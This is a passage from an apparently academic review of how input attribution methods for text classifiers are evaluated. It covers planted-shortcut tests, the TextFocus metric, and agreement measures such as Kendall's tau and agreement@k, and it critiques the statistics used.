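In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) designed such a test for developers looking for faults in a classifier. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task. For example, BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Attribution methods should reveal such shortcuts, but in one review a gradient method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while Gradient × Input and LIME gave it the lowest.

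The test has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Insert it into copies of some examples, and set their labels as the shortcut dictates.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Calculate attribution profiles with each method.
6. Measure how highly each method ranks the shortcut's tokens.

Bastings and colleagues added new tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that never occurred in the original data. They used three types of shortcut:

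- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate cases like "3 out of 10", where "3" means little by itself. The researchers also put one of the two tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that its presence alone would not mark an example as artificial.

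The experiments used short film reviews (SST-2, about 20 tokens each), film reviews about ten times longer (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The artificial examples made each dataset 20% larger. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. After training on the mixed data, every model got at least 99.7% of the artificial test examples right, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 points on average. Models trained on the original data got only 50% of the artificial examples right, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label.

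### Rankings that depend on the model

The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks in its top k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. A method that always finds only one token of a pair has a precision of 0.5. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
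|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

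On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found nearly every planted token. On the LSTM, it usually found only one token of each pair. Gradient × Input did badly on BERT but found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer, but they did not test this.

Success with one token also did not reliably predict success with two. For the LSTM on long film reviews, the precision of Gradient × Input fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context. A user would have had to read down to the 212th place in the ranking, on average, to find both tokens, compared with the 161st for random scores. The method must often have ranked one of the tokens near the bottom.

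The gradient's strong result on BERT contrasts with DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test, where LIME did better than the gradient, although the models and settings differed. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, and retraining can change attributions considerably, so small differences in the table mean little. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.99 to 0.43.

### Settings that change the result

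How a token's gradients were combined into one score mattered more than the choice between some of the methods. On BERT, the L1 and L2 norms did equally well, while the mean, which keeps the signs, had a precision of only about 0.4. Another research group had used the mean and found only 12% to 13% of the single-token shortcuts in short film reviews, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to using the mean. The Vanilla Gradient in ferret avoids this problem because it uses the L1 norm.

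The precision of Integrated Gradients depended heavily on its baseline. For single tokens in long film reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline and 0.28 with padding tokens, the baseline ferret uses. Precision also depended on whether the method explained the logit or the probability. With the mask baseline, its precision for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments was 0.69 for the logit and 0.27 for the probability. Averaging the gradient over 1,000 points instead of 100 made little difference.

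LIME's precision depended on the number of samples and on how it hid words. For single tokens in the same comments, raising the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 increased its precision on BERT from 0.67 to 0.98. For a token in context in short reviews, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the precision differed because fine-tuning had trained BERT on the unknown-word token but not on the mask token. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore distort an attribution method as well as the deletion tests that evaluate it.

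### Texts joined from different classes

Planting a shortcut requires training a new model. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) instead tests attribution methods on existing classifiers. It joins two or four texts into a "mosaic", half from a target class and half from other classes, and uses each method to explain the target class. Positive scores should fall on the texts from that class, and negative scores on the others. The mosaics contain only texts that the classifier labels correctly when given separately.

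The metric is

TextFocus = (P₁ + N₂) / (P₁ + N₁ + P₂ + N₂)

where P₁ and N₁ are the total sizes of the positive and negative scores in the target-class texts, and P₂ and N₂ are the totals in the other texts. Each text's scores are first divided by its length. Suppose a mosaic consists of "A joy" and "A bore", and the target class is "positive". If a method gives the first text the scores −0.1 and 0.6 and the second 0.1 and −0.3, TextFocus is (0.6 + 0.3) / 1.1 = 0.82. The equal lengths cancel out. Random scores would average about 0.5.

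The researchers tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers:

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Tweets labelled with emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. In a check on an untrained model, Integrated Gradients scored 0.51.

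These results may not contradict the gradient's success on BERT, because Mariotti and colleagues took the mean of each token's gradients so that the scores could have signs, and Bastings and colleagues had found that the mean did badly. Switching to the L2 norm wouldn't make the comparison fair, because a norm has no sign. If a classifier used the words "joy" and "bore" equally, a perfect unsigned profile would give them equal scores, and its TextFocus would be 0.5. TextFocus therefore can't show whether the norm of the gradient finds important words.

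Gradient SHAP's poor score is also puzzling, because the method averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input, which is close to what Integrated Gradients does. Noise or an unsuitable setting may explain the low score.

TextFocus also checks only which text receives the scores. In a positive review, a positive score for "the" counts as much as one for "great". Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that a review can contain evidence for both classes, as when a favourable review criticises the acting. A faithful method would lose points for marking that criticism as negative.

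### Whether the model uses the planted evidence

High accuracy on planted data doesn't prove that a model uses all the planted features and nothing else. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this using images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. A trained network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have lost points.

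The researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they know exactly how every pixel affects the output. The main network detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, which is a common default, but passed when the baseline was the images' true background colour, which is slightly lighter than black.

The hand-built network also let Zhang and colleagues check deletion tests against the correct answer. They ranked attribution methods by a deletion metric and by how well they matched the pixels that mattered. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.47 when the researchers made it react unpredictably to them, as trained networks may. This supports the objection that unfamiliar inputs distort deletion tests, but the data are images, and a hand-built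 network may not behave like a trained language model.

The same objection applies only partly to the shortcut experiments on text. Bastings and colleagues also tested examples in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the methods' results were very similar. A model could get these examples right only if the shortcut outweighed everything else in the text, so it is reasonable to expect the shortcut at the top of a profile. But the model may still use words such as "great" to some extent, and the experiment doesn't establish the correct order for the rest of the profile.

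It is less certain that the models used both tokens of the two-token shortcuts. A model that relied on "#0" and ignored the context token would still get all the artificial examples right, because every one of them contains the context token. The single tokens in the ordinary training examples make this less likely, but neither reported accuracy check would detect it. However, LIME and Integrated Gradients often found both tokens in the same LSTMs for which the gradient found only one, so the LSTMs probably did use both and the gradient missed one.

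A pretrained language model can sometimes answer from habits it already has, without using the planted evidence. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models with 2 to 27 billion parameters prompts containing ten worked examples, only one of which settled the rule. For instance, "aa → aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling, while "vvv → vvvvv" fits only adding two. An attribution method succeeded if it ranked the decisive example among the top two, which random choice would do 20% of the time.

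Even erasing each example and measuring the effect often failed to identify the decisive one. In one task, the rule was either to pick the letter in a fixed position or to pick the odd one out. Without the decisive example, the model Gemma-2-2B still answered 98% of the questions correctly when the rule was position, but only 0.5% when it was the odd one out. The model defaulted to position, so it didn't need the decisive example in about half of the prompts. Erasure found that example 58% of the time in this task, compared with 93% in the task about adding or doubling, where the default was weaker. In many of the apparent failures, erasure may therefore have correctly shown that the example made no difference.

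### Weak, combined and scattered evidence

The artificial tokens are also unusually easy to find. They determine the label without exception, and the model learns their embeddings only from the altered data. A method might rank such a token first because its embedding is unusual, even if the model didn't rely on it, and precision alone can't rule this out.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) uses a comparison that helps with both problems. It linked actors' names to positive or negative labels in about 0.3% of the film reviews used to train a GPT-2 classifier. The classifier got 84% of positive reviews right with the original actors' names, but only 54% when those were replaced with the name linked to negative reviews. The name therefore had a large effect, but the classifier still used other words. When the name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, it overrode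 everything else.

The researchers then checked whether each method scored the linked name higher than a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did, and so did the researchers' own method, which traces the output of influential attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) back to the input. They did not test the gradient norm, so it is unknown whether its success with artificial tokens extends to weaker, more natural shortcuts.

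Ye and colleagues' prompts give some evidence about how the methods handle combinations of examples, because the model can identify the rule from the decisive example only by comparing it with another example. The gradient norm tended to do better than Gradient × Input, and Integrated Gradients did worst of the gradient methods on all six tasks. These results broadly agree with those for BERT. But gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, and on three of the tasks no method did well.

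None of these experiments tests words that can replace each other, like "great" and "superb" in the earlier classifier, which both get a gradient of zero. A method that finds "#0" when it is the only shortcut, or when it works only with another token, may still miss two redundant shortcuts.

Sentiment in real reviews is often spread over many words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking tokens. Several methods were competitive when a single phrase contained the answer, but on film reviews all of them did much worse except the one the paper proposes. This deletion test used no planted evidence, so it has the weaknesses of such tests, but it suggests that success with one decisive phrase may not carry over to scattered evidence.

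Researchers have also planted evidence in prompts for models released since 2025. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid sentences that pair keys with values in long prompts and asked Qwen3-8B for the values of two, four or eight keys. They measured what share of the relevant tokens each method ranked in the top 10% of the input. Their method, which divides the change in the response's log-probability among the input tokens, found 67% for two keys, 47% for four and 14% for eight. Masking tokens separately found 39%, 9% and 1%. Some of this decline may come from the fixed limit of 10%, since more keys mean more relevant tokens. DeltaTrace's results declined similarly on Qwen3.5-9B.

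The comparison also plants evidence, but it leaves out plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME, so it doesn't test whether the rankings found on BERT and DistilBERT hold. It does show that planted-evidence tests and deletion tests can still rank methods differently. With four and eight keys on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace found more of the planted tokens than the competing method FlashTrace, but did worse when Liang and colleagues masked tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the response became less probable.

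## Measuring how far attribution methods agree

Comparing two attribution profiles requires only a measure of how closely they match, without the damaged texts used in deletion tests or the evidence inserted for planted-evidence tests. Some researchers have used such comparisons to judge a method by whether it agrees with the rest, while others have used them to find out how much the choice of method matters.

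### Attention and the first agreement test

In 2019, many papers presented attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with other measures of importance. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply, calls this requirement consistency.

Jain and Wallace trained LSTMs with an attention layer on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital records and other texts. For each test example they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's rank correlation:

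τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation can be as low as −1, which means the rankings are reversed. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 for one class of newsgroup posts to 0.47 for one class of hospital records. Replacing the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately raised it to between 0.48 and 0.84. The suspected reason for the lower correlation with the LSTM is that its internal state at each word also contains information about the other words, so a weight on that state isn't a weight on the word.

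They did not treat gradients as ground truth, and they acknowledged that nobody can say how strong the correlation should be. They also noted that unimportant words might add noise to τ. But that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which on average agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

### Other methods disagree too

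The test assumes that established methods agree well enough to serve as a standard. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked this in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* with five attribution methods, two kinds of network and five datasets. They trained each model three times and explained 500 test examples per run. The table shows the average τ for short film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (SNLI). Gradient SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, both estimate Shapley values.

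| Pair of methods | LSTM, film reviews | LSTM, sentence pairs | DistilBERT, film reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
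| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

For the LSTM on film reviews, attention does disagree with the five other methods. Its correlation with them is at most 0.14, while their correlations with one another are at least 0.44. For DistilBERT, the only pairs with a correlation above 0.3 on these two datasets are ones where one method builds on the other. Even the two estimates of Shapley values are almost uncorrelated.

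The large drop in agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT may be due to the model's structure, which can affect how closely two methods agree. Sarpong and Commey describe a proof that the two give equivalent scores for small changes in the input, but only in networks with a simple structure, and they warn that the result doesn't automatically extend to transformers. LSTMs don't strictly meet its conditions either.

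Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. If the other methods disagree, attention can't match all of them, and nothing indicates which one it should match. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words create a contradiction between a pair of sentences only in combination, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

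They also object that similar explanations can have unrelated rankings. For the review "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly every method highlighted "technically", and the highlighted texts look alike. Yet the average τ was 0.01, because τ also depends on the order of the remaining words.

These objections seem convincing for DistilBERT, but less so for the LSTM on film reviews, where several methods did agree. Neely and colleagues suggest instead trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition. This is harder to accept as a test of faithfulness, because it relies on the judgement of plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of such tests.

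### Comparing scores instead of ranks

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, blame the measure rather than the methods. Their example is a positive review with two invented profiles:

| Profile | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

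Both profiles score "great" far above the other six words, but they rank those six in opposite orders. Only the six pairs that include "great" have the same order in both profiles, and the other 15 pairs are reversed, so τ = (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues recommend r because tiny differences between unimportant words hardly affect it.

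Pearson's r has the opposite weakness, because one very high score that both profiles share can bring it close to 1, however the methods score the other words. In the experiments by Jukić and colleagues, r was generally higher than τ, which they take as a sign that τ had understated the agreement. But most of the difference could come from the two measures' different scales. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average over all pairs of methods was 0.15 for τ and 0.28 for r, and in normally distributed data an r of 0.28 corresponds to a τ of about 0.18. Neely and colleagues report similar results with r and τ.

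Changing the model had a larger effect. Jukić and colleagues added a penalty during training that keeps the network's internal state for each word close to that word's embedding, so that information from different words mixes less. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average r rose from 0.28 to 0.60, while the F1 score fell by only one point. The attribution methods were the same in both cases, so agreement depends on the model as well as the methods. Like masked fine-tuning, this remedy does not help with a classifier already in use.

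Agreement also varied between texts, in a way the researchers had not expected. On all four datasets, the methods agreed less on easy examples, which the model classified correctly after every round of training, than on ambiguous ones, which it got right only some of the time. For short film reviews, the average r was 0.24 for easy examples and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes barely affect the prediction, which leaves gradient methods little to measure. The classifier min(1, great + superb) behaves this way when both words are present. If they are right, much of the disagreement between methods comes from redundant evidence.

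### What practitioners call disagreement

A correlation over all words may not measure what users care about. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. Most looked at the top five to ten features. Interviewees considered two methods to disagree if they selected different top features (21 of 25), gave those features different signs (19) or ranked them differently (18). All but one thought that scores were not comparable between methods, which is evidence against using Pearson's r to measure what practitioners mean by disagreement.

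Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Two of them are

feature agreement = (tokens in both top-k selections) / k

rank agreement = (tokens with the same place in both selections) / k

For text, they trained an LSTM to sort news articles by topic and compared six methods with k = 11, about a quarter of the average article length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, but this measure is very strict. If one method puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other method's order, the two selections share 10 of 11 words, but each shared word is one place lower, so rank agreement is 0. For random rankings of 44 words, the expected value is 1/44, or 0.02. Feature agreement is less strict, with an expected value of 0.25 for random rankings, and it reached 0.61 for Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input.

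Gradient methods agreed best with one another. KernelSHAP agreed least with the other methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for LIME. But on images, where the features were whole regions, KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90. Such close agreement between these two related methods on images is weak evidence that they agree on text.

In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations for reoffending predictions made by a network with seven input features. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of those, only 14% proposed to settle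 them with a metric of fidelity to the model, half used rules of thumb such as picking a favourite method, and the rest had no clear procedure.

### Agreement@k

Both measures from Krishna and colleagues compare two methods at a time. Kamp and colleagues introduced a measure in 2023 that works for any number. It starts with the relevance of each token w, which is the share of the m methods that select it:

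r(w) = (number of methods with w in their top k) / m

Agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selects. Including the other tokens would give methods credit for agreeing that most words in a long sentence are unimportant.

For two methods, a token has relevance 1 if both select it and ½ if only one does. Let I be the number of tokens in both selections and U the number in at least one. Then

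agreement@k = [I + ½(U − I)] / U = ½(1 + I/U)

The fraction I/U is the Jaccard overlap, so agreement@k is (1 + Jaccard overlap)/2. Two top-4 selections that share two tokens contain six different tokens between them, which gives an overlap of 2/6 and a score of 0.67. The full scale for k = 4 is:

| Shared tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement@4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

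A score of 0.57 therefore means that two methods have only one word in four in common. The minimum score also depends on the number of methods (for six it is 1/6), so scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable.

Kamp and colleagues applied the measure to e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with human rationales. They trained DistilBERT ten times, chose the model whose profiles differed least from those of the other nine, and calculated profiles with ferret's six default methods. Partition SHAP and LIME agreed more than any other pair. The pairs that included plain Integrated Gradient or Gradient × Input agreed least, and the remaining pairs were in between.

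The scores changed with k, more for some methods than for others. Part of the change is automatic, because two selections must overlap more as k approaches the length of the sentence. Two random selections of four tokens score about 0.68 on average in a sentence of eight tokens, but only 0.53 in a sentence of 40. A fixed k therefore makes methods look more consistent on short texts. It can also select only one of two tokens with nearly equal attribution scores, or include a weak token to reach the required number.

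### Letting each profile set k

The remedy that Kamp and colleagues propose is dynamic k, which treats a profile like a series of measurements over time and counts its peaks:

1. Calculate the mean of all the scores in the profile.
2. Find the local peaks, which are tokens with a higher score than the token on either side.
3. Keep the peaks whose scores are above the mean.
4. Set k to the number of peaks kept, and select those tokens.

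For example, LIME scores the tokens in "Great movie for a great nap!" as −0.07, −0.08, 0.03, −0.01, −0.24, 0.17 and 0.06, with a mean of −0.02. "For" (0.03) and "nap" (0.17) are both peaks above the mean, so k is 2. An ordinary top-2 selection would contain "nap" and the exclamation mark. Dynamic k excludes the exclamation mark because it is next to a higher score and may belong to the same signal.

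On e-SNLI, the average k was 4.5 for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradient, compared with 4 for the annotators. Kamp and colleagues suggest that dynamic k could stand in for the human average in datasets without annotations.

They also found that dynamic k brought the two outlying methods closer to the rest. The table shows the gain in agreement over different fixed values of k.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
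|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

There was no gain above k = 5. The figures are also sums over pairs of methods, so the typical gain for one pair is even smaller.

Even these gains may not reflect real agreement, because dynamic k selects about seven tokens for each of the two methods. In a sentence of 24 tokens, roughly the average length, two random selections of four score about 0.55 and two random selections of seven score about 0.59. Chance alone could account for the difference between dynamic k and a fixed k of 4.

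### Comparison with shuffled profiles

Kamp and colleagues (2024) tested for this by randomly shuffling the scores in each profile and then applying dynamic k. A shuffled profile has the same scores as the original but no information about which score belongs to which token. If a method agrees with its own shuffled profiles as well as with other methods, either dynamic k is selecting too many tokens or the method has little in common with the others.

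Plain Integrated Gradient failed the test completely. It scored 0.60 with its shuffled profiles and at most 0.59 with any other method. Gradient × Input failed partly, scoring 0.59 with its shuffled profiles and between 0.56 and 0.60 with other methods.

The researchers then looked for a better threshold in step 3. They tried the median, the mean, and the mean plus or minus one or two standard deviations, computing each over all scores and over positive scores only. The mean of the positive scores worked best. In the LIME example, this threshold is (0.03 + 0.17 + 0.06)/3 = 0.09, which removes "for" and leaves only "nap". It also excludes peaks that are negative but less so than their neighbours, such as the second "great" in the Integrated Gradient × Input profile, which the original rule selects despite its score of −0.10.

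The next table gives agreement on tokens under both thresholds. The ranges run from a method's lowest score with another method to its highest.

| Method | Shuffled, mean of all scores | Other methods, mean of all scores | Shuffled, mean of positive scores | Other methods, mean of positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.81 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.81 |
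| Vanilla Gradient | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57–0.65 |

With the revised threshold, the average k lies between 3.3 and 4.6 for every method. Vanilla Gradient's results stay the same because its scores are never negative. Kamp and colleagues report that every method now beats its baseline, although in four cases the lowest score only equals the baseline.

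The revision makes dynamic k more sensible, but it doesn't make the methods agree. Integrated Gradient's highest agreement with another method fell from 0.59 to 0.58. It now exceeds agreement with the shuffled profiles only because that fell further, from 0.60 to 0.55. With selections of three or four tokens, a score of 0.58 means about one shared token, while Partition SHAP and LIME's score of 0.81 means two or three.

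Based on this evidence, Kamp and colleagues call Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient unreliable. For Integrated Gradient, this conclusion applies only to the plain version in ferret, because the published method agrees better with the other attribution methods.

### Agreement as a proxy for faithfulness

Disagreement with other methods shows that a method is unreliable only if the others are right. Kamp and colleagues tentatively suggest that a result is more credible when different methods confirm it. Such evidence can be strong. Suppose that two methods each name the most important word in a 24-word sentence, and each is right half the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong words, they name the same word 26% of the time, and that word is right in 96% of those cases.

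Suppose the methods are so similar that half the time the second copies the first. They then name the same word 63% of the time, more than twice as often as before, but that word is right in only 59% of those cases. This is not much better than either method alone, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

This applies to the strongest agreement in these studies, which is between related methods such as Partition SHAP and LIME. The agreement between Vanilla Gradient and the word-hiding methods is lower but more informative, because they calculate their scores in quite different ways. Vanilla Gradient's highest score in the table, 0.68, must be with Partition SHAP or LIME, since no other method's range goes that high. A score of 0.68 corresponds to about two shared tokens out of four, clearly more than chance.

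Which method looks like an outlier also depends on which other methods are in the group. Take Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT on film reviews. In a group of Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT, the first two have a correlation of 0.50 with each other, and DeepLIFT is the outlier, with a correlation of 0.05 with each. In a group of DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the outlier is Integrated Gradients. A fair vote among methods would need one representative for each distinct way of interpreting a model, and Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that assembling such a group is difficult.

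A method that disagrees with the others may also be correctly measuring a different quantity. Sarpong and Commey state as a principle that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Agreement is hard to interpret too, because methods with nothing in common make independent errors but may measure different quantities, and methods that measure the same quantity often share a procedure. For example, KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values if it uses every subset of the features. A match between a sampled version and the exact calculation shows that the sample was large enough, not that Shapley values describe how the model reached its prediction.

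Jukić and colleagues accept that the approach assumes most methods are close to the truth, and that they can't verify this. They still consider agreement useful alongside other tests. They also hold that a trained model can have only one ranking of features for a given decision. Neely and colleagues doubt this, and the two-word classifier is a counterexample.

In the doctoral thesis *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models* (September 2026), Kamp makes the case for comparing methods, which the thesis calls methodological triangulation. Kamp treats each explanation as an approximation of a latent true explanation, which may never be observable, and traces the differences between methods to biases, meaning systematic deviations of models and methods. Kamp argues that understanding these biases can bring researchers closer to the true explanation. This is more careful than accepting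 whatever most methods agree on, since most methods could share a bias. Experiments are needed to test whether outlying methods are more biased.

The assumption that there is a single true explanation is debatable, and it is easiest to defend when the question is precisely specified. For a given model, baseline and way of hiding words, each token has a definite Shapley value, and several estimates can help to find it. The question of which words are most important may have no definite answer unless it is specified further.

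The shortcut experiments by Bastings and colleagues partly test whether agreement is a good proxy for faithfulness. Gradient × Input, an outlier on DistilBERT, did badly at finding shortcuts on the closely related BERT. On LSTMs, where Krishna and colleagues found that it agreed well with Vanilla Gradient, it found all the single-token shortcuts. In both cases, its agreement with other methods was consistent with how well it found shortcuts. But this evidence covers only one method, the datasets differed, and even on LSTMs Gradient × Input could miss a two-token shortcut.

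## Which kinds of words each method selects

Any bias in a method may show in the kinds of words it selects. Kamp and colleagues looked for such patterns in the 2024 study that introduced the comparison with shuffled profiles. They hypothesized that methods disagree partly because each one prefers certain classes of words, such as nouns or punctuation marks.

The first example is a 13-token text about shipyard workers. No two methods selected the same four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one selection. But nearly all the methods selected some part of "are standing" and some part of "are unloading". The methods often selected different words from the same place in the text.

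### Stop words and punctuation

Kamp and colleagues reused the DistilBERT classifier and the 9,842 e-SNLI sentence pairs from their agreement scores. They took the top four tokens from each profile, to match the average number that annotators marked. Among these tokens, they counted stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"), punctuation marks, and the five parts of speech that annotators marked most often: nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions and determiners.

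Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradient and Integrated Gradient × Input selected many stop words, and punctuation made up roughly 10% of their selections. The selections of Vanilla Gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP were more like people's. The table gives the shares, calculated from the paper's test statistics and rounded to the nearest percent.

| Selected by | Stop words | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
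| Vanilla Gradient | 14% | 1% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% |
| Partition SHAP | 21% | 3% |
| Annotators | 20% | 1% |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 34% | 10% |
| Integrated Gradient | 38% | 9% |
| Gradient × Input | 40% | 11% |

Kamp and colleagues checked the grouping with chi-square tests, which estimate how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. They compared each of the last three methods in the table with the other three methods and with the annotators, separately for stop words, punctuation and parts of speech. Of these 36 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference: 11 of 12 for stop words, 8 of 12 for parts of speech and 6 of 12 for punctuation. They found no significant differences within either group. Six of the 11 non-significant comparisons between the groups involved Integrated Gradient × Input, which they place roughly between the groups.

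The outcome of such a test depends on the number of tokens. If one method puts a of its 100 tokens on punctuation and another puts b of its 100 there, the statistic (with the usual correction for small samples) is

χ² = 200(|a − b| − 1)² / [(a + b)(200 − a − b)]

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For Vanilla Gradient (1) and Gradient × Input (11), this gives 200 × 9² / (12 × 188) = 7.18, which is the published value. All the other published values for stop words and punctuation fit 100 tokens per method too, so Kamp and colleagues seem to have entered percentages instead of counts. Each method actually selected about 39,000 tokens. With that many, the test would find even the two-point difference in stop words between Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input significant. The lack of significant differences within the groups therefore means little.

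The tests also assume that the methods and the annotators made their selections independently, which can't be right because all six methods explained the same model on the same sentences, and some share most of a formula. Four tokens from one sentence pair aren't independent either. A safer test would resample whole sentence pairs and recalculate the difference each time. The gap in stop words (14–21% against 34–40%) is so large that it would almost certainly remain, and it is a better reason to accept the two groups than the number of significant results.

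### A preference, or the lack of one

The 10% share for punctuation, which Kamp and colleagues describe as a preference, is close to what random selection would produce. The examples average 24 tokens and normally contain two full stops, so full stops make up about 8% of the tokens, and commas add a little more. Stop words are so common in English that a share near 40% may also be close to chance. The three methods may be selecting punctuation and stop words at about the rate expected by chance, while annotators and the other methods avoid them.

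This reading would explain how Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input can favor similar kinds of words without agreeing well on which words to select. Their shares differ by at most two points, but with the original version of dynamic k, Integrated Gradient agreed slightly better with its own shuffled profiles than with any other method, including Gradient × Input. If both selections were nearly random, they would reflect the mix of words in the text but rarely contain the same words.

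Kamp and colleagues suggest another explanation for the full stops. Some methods may detect roughly where an important word is but not which token it is. In "The workers are unloading the ships.", a high score for the full stop would then reflect the importance of "ships", the word next to it. They think the model is very unlikely to use full stops as a cue, because nearly every sentence ends with one, whatever the label. This is a good reason to doubt that the model learned to associate full stops with a label, but its output could still change if a full stop were missing, so a high score for one isn't necessarily an error.

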